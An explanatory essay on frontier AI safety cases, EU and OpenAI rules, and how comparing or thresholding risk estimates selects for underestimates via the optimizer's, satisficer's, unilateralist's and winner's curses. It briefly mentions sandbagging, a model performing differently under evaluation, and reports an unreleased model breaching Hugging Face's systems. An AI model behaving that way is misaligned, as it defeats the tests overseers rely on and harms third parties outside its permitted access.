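# Competing AI safety cases: does comparison reward the developer that understates risk most?

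## What is a safety case, and when do regulators compare them?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries write safety cases to persuade a regulator, or their own board, to let them build or operate something dangerous. Researchers, governments and AI developers have recently taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

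The developer usually writes the safety case for its own system. It knows the system best, but it also stands to gain from approval. This is a particular problem when a regulator or the public compares several safety cases and prefers the one with the lowest stated risk. The preferred developer may have the safest system, or it may be the most optimistic, meaning that it stated its risk furthest below the true level, whether by honest error or on purpose. How much a developer gains from optimism depends on whether the regulator checks each developer against a fixed limit or picks the best of five.

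### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim to be shown, for instance that the risk of some catastrophe stays below a given level. The arguments connect the evidence to that claim. The evidence includes test results, expert consultations and reports from outside testers. The scope sets the conditions under which the claim holds: which version of the system, who has access to it and which safeguards are running. The reader presumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. Safety engineers also speak of defeaters, doubts that would break a step of the argument if they turned out to be true. A thorough developer looks for them and either answers each one or admits that it is still open.

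The same paper sketches a case for an AI model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer makes an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. To support this, the developer sets red lines for dangerous abilities, tests whether the model has crossed any, and attaches the results with a report from external red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software. Once actual improvement exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

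An obvious defeater is that the tests did not draw out everything the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling models with dangerous capabilities, treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. It also lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under evaluation than in real conditions, as a risk to study. In either case, the developer in the example could report its test results accurately and still reach a false conclusion.

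Another difficulty is that nobody can observe a frequency as low as one in ten million per year by testing. The developer has to infer it from threat scenarios, guesses about how many people would attempt an attack, and a judgement about how much the model would help them. Two careful teams could get very different numbers from the same test results. Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness, but it shows that developers have much more room for optimism in the argument than in the measurements.

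A company writes a safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. Sometimes the regulator is also the reviewer. From here on, "assessor" means a person or body other than the applicant that checks the case. OpenAI's usual reviewer, the Safety Advisory Group, is not an assessor in this sense because it consists of OpenAI's own leaders. The group recommends whether to release a model, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

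Safety cases became more common after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that complying with design rules did not push companies to examine their systems as a whole. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Some critics have warned that safety cases can give false assurance, because an adequate one is hard to write and review.

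### How it differs from a risk estimate and a system card

A risk estimate is a number or a grade for how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A safety case may contain one, but it also has to explain why the estimate is credible and why the estimated risk is low enough to accept. A regulator who compares only the estimates from different safety cases therefore ignores most of what the cases contain.

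A system card is the public document that a developer releases with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. It can list many results without arguing that they show the risk is acceptable. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's, sets out a company's safety plan for all its models. Showing that a model complied with the framework does not complete a safety case, because the developer would still have to explain why compliance keeps the risk acceptable.

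The nearest thing to a safety case in current law is the Safety and Security Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, the developer must use the report to justify why it considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margins it has built in. It must also name the foreseeable circumstances in which the justification would fail, which is close to a list of defeaters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets EU and Californian law, keeps the Model Report separate from the system card. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described full safety cases for AI training as an "aspirational north star". So anyone who compares developers today is mostly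 comparing model reports and system cards, which sometimes contain only part of the argument for safety.

### Four ways to weigh one case against another

Suppose three developers put the yearly risk of a catastrophe from their systems at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50,000.

Under ranked approval, the decision-maker compares the applicants and chooses those that look best. If only one licence is available, the developer that reports a risk of 1 in 50,000 gets it, however it arrived at that figure. Every applicant therefore has a reason to report a lower risk than it expects its rivals to report, and there is no level below which a lower figure stops helping.

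Under threshold approval, by contrast, each applicant passes or fails against a fixed limit, whatever its rivals do. With a limit of 1 in 5,000, all three developers pass, and the one at 1 in 20,000 would gain nothing by claiming 1 in 50,000. A fourth developer whose honest estimate is 1 in 4,000 has a motive to understate its risk, but only as far as the limit. Optimistic estimates still let some dangerous systems through, but developers have no reason to undercut each other's estimates.

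A relative standard accepts a system if it is no more dangerous than one already in use. The decision depends on two risk estimates, and an applicant can improve its position by being optimistic about its own system or pessimistic about the system it chose for comparison. If the older system was more dangerous than everyone thought, the standard can accept a new system that is just as dangerous.

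Developers can compete for public trust without a regulator. Customers, investors, journalists and legislators judge which developer is safest, partly from what the developers publish. The incentives resemble those of ranked approval, because a developer gains more from a good impression when its rivals make a worse one, but there are no fixed criteria or decision date.

AI regulators do not use ranked approval, but the other three exist in some form. Threshold approval exists in a weak form, in which developers largely set the thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The EU Code and OpenAI's own rules both contain relative standards. Developers also compete for public trust. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the coming release of its Astra model, reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests where users try to trick a model into helping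 with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also called Astra "our most aligned model to date". OpenAI ran these tests itself and compared Astra with its own earlier model, so readers cannot compare the 91.5% with a competitor's figure unless the competitor ran the same tests.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union has the most developed rules. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Providers can choose to meet these duties by following the Code of Practice. The European Commission says the Code's safety section applies only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed this would be about 5 to 15 companies. The duties took effect in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able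 to enforce them by demanding information, obtaining access to models or ordering recalls.

A provider that has signed the Code must deliver its Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time the model reaches the market, or up to 15 days later in some circumstances. It can release the model without waiting for the office's verdict, so this is not a licensing system. The provider also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify, and decides whether the model meets them. The office can review the criteria and the decision afterwards and intervene.

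The Code does bring in other developers another way, by repeatedly requiring "state of the art" methods. It defines these as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. A provider's methods therefore have to keep up with its competitors'. This comparison should raise standards, because it concerns how carefully a developer looked for danger, not how little it claims to have found. Under the Code, providers should also give their risk staff incentives that discourage both underestimating and overestimating risk. This is the only place where the Code directly addresses optimism, and it relies on providers to arrange those incentives.

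In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence persuades officials or whether they compare evidence from different developers.

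Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and issue transparency reports for new models, and New York takes a similar approach. In the United Kingdom, "Guardrails for growth", a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found no independent verification of safety claims. The UK's AI Security Institute is well staffed. In 2025 the Code's chairs praised it for recruiting leading experts but added that it had no regulation to enforce.

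No regulator in these jurisdictions is known to rank safety cases. Some doubt remains about the United States because its criteria are secret, but its publicly known actions concerned particular models and did not choose among applicants. The selection effect that ranking would produce is therefore a forecast about AI regulation, and the evidence for it has to come from fields where ranking already happens.

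A regulator that tried to rank AI safety cases now would also find that they measure different things. OpenAI alone uses two definitions of catastrophe. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy legislators, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A system with a stated one-in-a-million risk under the first definition could be more dangerous than a system with a stated one-in-a-hundred-thousand risk under the second. Because each company writes its own criteria, ranking them by stated risk would reward a company for choosing a favorable definition as readily as for having a low estimate.

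### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code of Practice lets a developer skip some duties for a model that is no riskier than an accepted one. The official text, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, calls the older model a "safe reference model" and the newer one a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, so the newer one might qualify as similarly safe for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

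A model must meet three conditions to serve as a reference. First, it must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. Second, its developer must have "sufficient visibility" into how the model works and what it can do. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The first condition is generous because it allows a model from before July 2025 to serve as a reference without ever having gone through the Code's assessment.

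The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. Second, its scores on tests of general and risk-specific capability must be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference, although the developer may disregard minor increases that add no material risk. Third, there must be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably raise the risk. Where the developer is unsure, it must add a sufficiently wide safety margin.

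The text does not exclude models from other companies, but the visibility condition limits the choice. The Code presumes sufficient visibility for a developer's own models, and for any model where the developer has all the information it would need for a full risk assessment, including the parameters (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour). OpenAI does not have that information about Anthropic's models, nor Anthropic about OpenAI's. A developer could try to show sufficient visibility without the presumption, most plausibly for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but the parameters alone may not provide enough information about training and safeguards. For the leading closed models, the provision in practice lets a company compare a new model with its own older ones.

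The capability tests narrow the exemption further, because a flagship that outscores everything its maker has released before cannot qualify. The exemption therefore mainly helps smaller, cheaper or lightly revised models. It also seems to prevent a slow drift in which each model serves as the reference for a slightly riskier successor, because any later reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that relied on the exemption has skipped parts of it.

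The exemption frees the developer from using independent external evaluators for the risk in question and from publishing a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. This removes some of the checks that might reveal a wrong comparison, leaving the AI Office to rely on the developer's own justification in the Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

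A separate exemption in the Code does extend to competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the duty to protect a model against theft does not apply if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters the public can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing something worse than what is free. But by releasing a powerful open-weight model, one company can lift the security duty from every developer with a weaker one.

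### OpenAI's clause on its rivals

Under OpenAI's relative standard, a competitor's conduct can affect the company's own requirements. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism.

The full clause adds several conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It may then change its own safeguards in the affected area only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to validate that claim. The clause is based on marginal risk, the idea that OpenAI's strict protection prevents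 less harm if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere with weak protection.

If several developers reason this way, the least cautious one can set the level around which the others settle. Suppose one company releases a model with poor safeguards against biological misuse. A second relaxes its own safeguards to somewhat above that level, and a third does the same. Both can argue that their own step added little to the danger, and both are still more protective than the first company. The clause's stated aim is to avoid a race to the bottom, and requiring developers to stay above the rival does set a floor, but the height of that floor depends on the rival's safeguards.

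The clause also means that a developer that wants to relax its safeguards benefits from overestimating its competitor's risk, and OpenAI makes that assessment itself. Even when the clause isn't invoked, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards suffice. It relies on public evidence about what other companies have done, so a competitor that publishes little could look less safe than it is. One threshold for biological risk in the same framework avoids this problem because it is based on how much the model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021, a baseline that new releases by competitors can't change.

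It is unclear whether the clause will survive. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face's systems and early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattack capability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework but gave no new wording and did not mention the clause. Two weeks later, it confirmed Astra's Critical rating under the existing framework and justified the planned release by the strength of its own safeguards, without citing competitors' actions. On 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The clause is absent from the *Frontier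 Governance Framework* of May 2026, but that document supplements rather than replaces the *Preparedness Framework*, so the April 2025 wording remained the latest known version of the clause.

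## Why is the lowest of several honest risk estimates usually too low?

Suppose several developers estimate the risk of their own systems, honestly and with equal care, and a regulator picks the lowest estimate. On average, that estimate will be too low, even though no developer was biased towards optimism. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it can be large. The paper is about decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed by it. With safety cases, the best-looking option has the lowest estimated risk, so the chosen system will, on average, be more dangerous than its developer stated.

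A risk estimate can be low because the system is safe or because the estimate is mistakenly low, and a regulator who picks the lowest figure favours both. Before the comparison, any given developer was as likely to overestimate its risk as to underestimate it, but the developer with the lowest estimate probably ranks first partly because it underestimated. The winner's curse in auctions works the same way, since the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value tends to win it.

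### The proof and the size of the gap

The proof takes two inequalities, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out for values and which work for risks with the signs reversed. Assume that every estimate is unbiased, meaning that if a developer could repeat its assessment many times with fresh errors, the estimates would average out to the true risk. Call the developer with the lowest estimate C, for chosen, and the developer with the truly safest system S. They may be the same developer. Then:

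estimate(C) − truth(C) ≤ estimate(C) − truth(S) ≤ estimate(S) − truth(S)

The first step holds because C's true risk is at least as high as S's, so subtracting it leaves a smaller or equal number. The second holds because C has the lowest estimate. The expression on the right averages zero, since S's estimate is unbiased and which developer is safest doesn't depend on the estimates. The expression on the left, the error in the chosen estimate, therefore averages zero or less. It averages less than zero if there is some chance that another developer's estimate is lower than S's.

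The argument doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent across developers, or the developers' evidence to be equally good, though these things do affect the size of the gap. Smith and Winkler calculated the gap for equally good options whose errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The chosen estimate is on average 0.56 standard deviations too favourable with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. Each added option widens the gap by less than the one before.

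### A worked example

Suppose every developer's system has a true risk of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 per year. Each developer makes an honest estimate, and the estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of one power of ten, so about two thirds fall between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The table applies Smith and Winkler's gaps to this case.

| Developers compared | Gap in standard deviations | Lowest estimate is too low by | Typical lowest estimate |
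|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | about 4 times | 1 in 37,000 |
| 3 | 0.85 | about 7 times | 1 in 70,000 |
| 5 | 1.16 | about 15 times | 1 in 150,000 |
| 10 | 1.54 | about 35 times | 1 in 350,000 |

These are averages on a logarithmic scale, which treats estimates ten times too high and ten times too low as equal errors. An ordinary average would be misleading here because a few very high estimates would dominate it. In this example, the ordinary average is about 1 in 700, although half of the honest estimates are below the true risk of 1 in 10,000.

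Risk estimates by competent analysts can differ by a standard deviation of about one power of ten. The best evidence comes from a European exercise around 2000, reported in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), in which seven teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. The teams included the British safety regulator and several established risk consultancies and research institutes. They visited the site together, received the same documents and agreed on common assumptions. Six of them then estimated yearly frequencies for a common list of accidents. For a break in the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks, the highest estimate was about once in 270 years and the lowest about once in 7 million years. Across the eleven accidents listed, the typical standard deviation works out at a little under one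 power of ten.

No one was competing for approval in that exercise, so the spread of estimates reasonably reflects honest disagreement. Much of it came from choices that are each easy to defend, such as which database of equipment failures to use, which causes of failure to include and how many metres of pipe to count. Engineers have long experience of storing ammonia and can consult failure records. There is much less evidence for estimating catastrophic risk from AI, so those estimates would probably vary even more.

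Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise in which the teams' own error ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between their estimates. A regulator therefore can't learn how unreliable the estimates are just by asking each developer for its margin of error.

With this much scatter, the highest of three estimates for equally dangerous systems would typically be about 50 times the lowest by chance alone. Estimates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50,000 from three developers would be unusually close together. A regulator who licensed the third system because it looked five times safer than the first would have almost no evidence that it was.

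Choosing the system with the lowest estimate can still be a good decision, even when that estimate is too low. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how businesses choose among options they have tested, separate the error in the winner's estimate from regret, which is what the decision-maker loses by not picking the truly best option. When all the systems are equally dangerous, regret is zero whichever one the regulator picks. In their simulations, uncorrected estimates were the best guide for choosing the winner, although other methods were often better for estimating how good it was.

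The lowest estimate does harm when the regulator treats it as the true risk. Suppose the regulator would not knowingly allow a risk above 1 in 50,000. It compares three developers, sees a lowest estimate of 1 in 70,000 and grants that developer a licence. The true risk is 1 in 10,000, five times the regulator's limit, so it should have refused all three.

### A fixed limit has the same problem

Threshold approval does not compare developers, but it still selects for estimates that are too low, because an error that lowers a risk estimate helps it get under the limit just as it helps it come first. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, calls the threshold version the most general of the three curses, since it needs neither an auction nor a set of options to choose from.

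In the same example, if the regulator sets the limit at the true risk of 1 in 10,000, half the cases pass, and their estimates are on average about 6 times too low. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, only 16% pass, and their estimates are on average about 33 times too low. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, 84% pass, and their estimates are on average only 2 times too low.

These figures follow from the formula for the mean of a truncated normal distribution, that is, a bell curve with everything on one side of a limit removed. If the estimates have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of those below a limit L is:

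μ − σ × φ(a) / Φ(a), where a = (L − μ) / σ

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of a, which is also the share of cases that pass. Risks are expressed as powers of ten, so in the example μ is −4 and σ is 1. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, a is 0, and the average passing estimate is 0.399 / 0.5 = 0.80 powers of ten below the truth, a factor of about 6. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, a is −1, and the shortfall is 0.242 / 0.159 = 1.53 powers of ten, a factor of about 33. These too are averages on the logarithmic scale.

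So the stricter the limit, the less a regulator can trust the estimates that meet it. *Naive Calibration* (2022), a paper on investment decisions, describes an entrepreneur who doesn't recognize this effect. She has records only of the projects she accepted, which returned less than she had estimated. She concludes that her estimates are biased and raises her standard for accepting a project. The higher standard makes the apparent bias worse, so she raises it again. If a regulator noticed that approved systems caused more accidents than their safety cases implied, and responded only by lowering the limit, the gap could likewise widen and lead the regulator to lower the limit again.

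A strict limit can still greatly reduce risk if some systems are safer than others. It achieves nothing in the example only because every system is equally dangerous, so luck alone decides which ones pass. Suppose instead that developers' true risks vary around 1 in 10,000 with a standard deviation of one power of ten, the same as the errors in their estimates. About a quarter of cases then meet a limit of 1 in 100,000. The systems that pass are on average about 8 times safer than the typical system, although their estimates are still about 8 times too low.

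Threshold approval also has an advantage over ranking, because each additional developer makes the lowest estimate in a ranking less accurate but does not affect the error in a typical passing case.

### How real differences in safety change the result

In a ranking, too, the more the systems truly differ, the more often the lowest estimate belongs to the safest system, and the smaller the average error. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options spaced evenly apart, but the disappointment figures they printed for that case are wrong. They traced the mistake to the simulation model in a 2007 correction. The old figures still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's 2019 notes.

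The difference between the original and corrected figures is large enough to matter. Suppose the three true risks are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the estimates scatter by one power of ten, as before. The original figures put the lowest estimate too low by 0.22 powers of ten on average, a factor of less than 2, but the corrected gap is 0.54, a factor of about 3.5. The paper correctly reported that the regulator picks the safest system 73% of the time. Even when each system is a hundred times safer than the next, the lowest estimate is too low by a factor of about 1.6, whereas the original figures implied almost no error.

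*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives a formula for the gap with any number of competitors. The gap depends on the reliability of the estimates, meaning the share of the variation between them that reflects real differences. If the reliability is zero, all the variation is error and the gaps are those in the table above. For higher reliabilities, those gaps are multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability. If half the variation is real, the lowest of three estimates is about 4 times too low, and the lowest of ten is about 12 times too low.

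Nobody has measured how reliable risk estimates for frontier AI are. The leading developers train similar models with similar methods, which suggests that their true risks may not be very far apart. But their safeguards, internal security and care during training could differ a lot.

### Errors that developers share

The argument so far assumes that developers' errors are independent, but in practice developers would share many of them. Ben-Haim reproduces a simple example from Smith and Winkler's paper that shows the effect of shared errors. Two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. In terms of risk, if the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two estimates is too low, in which case the regulator will pick a low one. If the two errors always match, the chance is 50%, and the chosen estimate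 is correct on average.

Shared errors therefore weaken the optimizer's curse, but they can make every estimate too low at once. If three quarters of the variance in the estimates for the ten equally dangerous systems came from a source common to all the developers, the lowest estimate would be about 6 times too low on average, down from 35. But about one time in six, the shared error alone would make every developer's estimate at least 7 times too low. The estimates would still agree fairly well, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

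If standard AI tests fail to reveal what models can do, every developer that relies on them will share the resulting error. The EU Code's "state of the art" requirement may also make developers more likely to miss the same risks.

Collecting more opinions does not help much either. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators. Their random errors still average out, so the panel becomes more confident while remaining almost as biased as a single member.

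Estimating the winner's risk again with fresh data works if the first estimate was low by chance, because the luck is unlikely to repeat. It can fail if the second estimate is biased in the same direction as the first. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show this for algorithms that make decisions such as which city to send a refugee to. They simulated a programme in which no way of placing refugees could beat random assignment, yet a standard evaluation method reported employment gains of around 60%. They also constructed cases where the false gains remain even if a second model, trained on separate data, does the evaluating. Both models make the same systematic mistakes, and the algorithm has picked the placements where those mistakes look like benefits.

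A single team can also repeat the same error in every estimate it makes. The ammonia exercise shows signs of this. One team gave the highest frequency for nine of the eleven accidents, while another gave the lowest, or tied for it, for six. There is no reason to think either was dishonest, since they had made different choices about data and methods and applied them throughout. But if the teams had been competing for the lowest figure, the second would have won or tied about half the time, rather than the one time in six expected by chance. An AI developer with similarly optimistic habits could give the lowest estimate for one model after another, which might look like a good safety record.

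### Weak evidence has an advantage

Ranking developers by their risk estimates also favours those with the worst evidence. Arbuzov gives an extreme case in which one of ten bidders knows exactly what the prize is worth. Similarly, if ten systems are equally dangerous and one developer has measured its own risk perfectly, that developer will have the lowest estimate only if all nine rivals overestimate theirs. The chance of that is 1 in 2⁹, or about 1 in 500. If its evidence were as noisy as everyone else's, its chance would be 1 in 10.

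The developers with the noisiest evidence also come last more often than their share, since large errors go in both directions. But a regulator that picks only from the top of the list never approves the cases at the bottom, so overestimates of risk there do not offset the underestimates at the top. With two developers, noisier evidence does not make a developer more likely to come first, because each still has an even chance. With three or more, careful measurement is a disadvantage, and the disadvantage grows with the number of developers.

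With a fixed limit, better evidence makes an acceptable system more likely to pass and an unacceptable one less likely, as it should. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 and a system's true risk is 1 in 10,000. A developer whose estimates scatter by one power of ten has a 16% chance of passing. If better testing halves the scatter, that chance falls to about 2%. But if the limit were 1 in 1,000, which the system meets, the same improvement would raise the chance from 84% to 98%. A ranking doesn't reward better evidence in this way when the competing systems are about equally safe.

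Uneven evidence is the main reason the order of the estimates can be wrong and not just their level. If all the evidence is equally good, a regulator can correct every estimate by the same rule without changing which one is lowest. If the evidence is uneven, a stated risk of 1 in 50,000 backed by thorough testing may deserve to rank ahead of 1 in 200,000 backed by hardly any. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards a prior expectation, and moves it further when its evidence is weaker.

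### When each developer decides for itself

The argument so far assumes that somebody compares or approves the safety cases. Today AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release, even in the EU. The selection effect remains without a regulator, because the developer that thinks its release is safest is the most likely to go ahead.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses a situation in which several people or organisations can each take an action that would affect everyone. All of them want to serve the common good. Each independently estimates the action's value, with errors as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if its estimate is positive. A harmful action will therefore happen if just one of them overestimates its value by enough to make the estimate positive.

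Say the true value is V, which is negative, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that F(x) is the chance of an error smaller than x. One agent correctly holds back with probability F(−V). All N agents hold back with probability F(−V) to the power N, so the chance that at least one acts is:

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single agent makes the mistake 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is about 82%. Adding agents makes the average of their estimates more accurate, but the outcome here depends on the most optimistic estimate, which becomes less accurate.

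The 16% also appears in the threshold example, where the true risk was ten times the limit. So if four developers each judged their own system against a limit of 1 in 100,000 when the true risk was 1 in 10,000, there would be an even chance that at least one of them released its system in good faith. The same chance applies to a single developer that repeats its assessment four times with fresh errors and relies on the most favourable result.

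How well the model fits AI depends on the decision. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the action has the same value whoever takes it. This is roughly true of publishing the parameters of an AI model above some level of capability, since one publication makes the capability available to everybody. The assumption fits less well when each developer releases a different system with its own safeguards, because one developer's confidence might then be justified.

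The strongest objection to the argument, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that many historical advances came from people who acted against the views of most of their peers. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably thought that wrong. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies suppressed independent action so heavily that some extra boldness may have brought them closer to the right amount of it. Whether or not this reply succeeds, the historical examples are a poor guide to AI releases, because Ellsberg had strong personal reasons to keep quiet, while a developer that releases a model can expect customers and revenue.

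Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the agents could share their evidence, take a vote or defer to an institution with authority over the decision. In their simulation with five agents, a majority vote did nearly as well as knowing the true value. They also point out problems with these remedies that apply to AI. If the institution is a national government, the unilateralist's curse can reappear between countries, because the country that judges the action most favourably is the most likely to allow it. If any one of several institutions can veto the action, the most pessimistic one decides, and the error runs the other way. A vote among those able to act also leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. Comparing developers' safety cases likewise leaves out people who considered frontier models too dangerous to build, so the comparison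 starts with a group that has already selected itself for optimism.

An agent can also correct for the curse on its own by asking what its estimate would be worth if every other agent had considered the same question and decided against acting, because its own decision changes the outcome only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the estimate an agent should require before acting when the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The estimate should exceed 0.54 if there are two agents and 1 if there are four. To work this out, an agent has to know roughly how many others are in the same position, how large their errors are and whether they are making the same correction. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this. Bidders in auctions face almost the same calculation, with their own money at stake.

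## Do bidders in auctions correct for the winner's curse?

Experienced bidders often correct for the winner's curse, at least roughly, when they pay for their own overestimates and discover them fairly soon. Beginners mostly don't, and five construction executives who bid in a laboratory did no better than students. An AI developer with an optimistic safety case would have less reason to correct it than an oil company has to correct a bid, and less opportunity to learn how.

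### The oil leases

The idea of the winner's curse comes from the oil company Arco, which once won every lease it bid on in a sale and strained its budget for a couple of years. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, three of its engineers, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, had the job of preventing a repeat. In 1971 they published an explanation of why winning so often was a bad sign. A company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued, so its estimates can be right on average across all its bids and still be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* (Oren and Williams, 1975) checked this reasoning with a mathematical model and found that it holds well beyond oil.

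The engineers also claimed that oil companies had earned poor returns on offshore leases "year after year" because they ignored this effect. In their survey of the research, *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, Kagel and Levin (2001) recall that many economists were sceptical, because the claim implied that large companies kept repeating an expensive mistake. Talk of a curse could also have been a ploy to get rivals to bid less.

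An oil lease auction is close to a pure common-value auction, in which the prize is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much when they bid. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the item is worth to it, so winning gives it no reason to think the item is worth less. Most real auctions have elements of both. The government sold the offshore leases in first-price sealed-bid auctions, in which each company submitted one secret bid and the highest bidder paid its bid.

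### How far to lower a bid

Suppose several companies bid for a lease, and each has an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within $30 million of the true value. One company's estimate is $100 million, which is its best guess if it has no other information. But if all the companies bid in line with their estimates, it will win only when its estimate is the highest, and the highest estimate is usually too high.

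On average, n estimates divide the $60 million range into n + 1 equal gaps, and the highest estimate lies one gap below the top. With four companies, each gap is $12 million, so the highest estimate is on average $18 million above the true value. The company should therefore assume that the lease will be worth $82 million if it wins, and bid less than that to make a profit. Economists call lowering the bid in this way "shading". In general, if estimates fall within a distance ε of the truth, the highest is too high by ε × (n − 1) / (n + 1) on average.

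The table applies Kagel and Levin's formulas to a company whose estimate is $100 million. The last column is approximately the equilibrium bid, which no company could improve on if the others followed the same rule.

| Companies bidding | Highest estimate is too high by | Break-even bid | Margin for profit | Equilibrium bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10m | $90m | $20m | $70m |
| 4 | $18m | $82m | $12m | $70m |
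| 7 | $22.5m | $77.5m | $7.5m | $70m |
| 10 | $24.5m | $75.5m | $5.5m | $70m |

The break-even bid falls as rivals join, because outbidding nine companies is stronger evidence of an overestimate than outbidding one. But competition also leads bidders to accept a smaller profit margin, which raises bids. In this example the two effects nearly cancel, so the best bid hardly changes. With other patterns of error, the best bid can rise or fall as rivals join.

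A company that overlooks the correction accounts only for the way competition reduces its margin. If every company subtracts only the margin in the table from its own estimate, the winner on average makes $10 million with two bidders, loses $6 million with four, and loses $15 million with seven.

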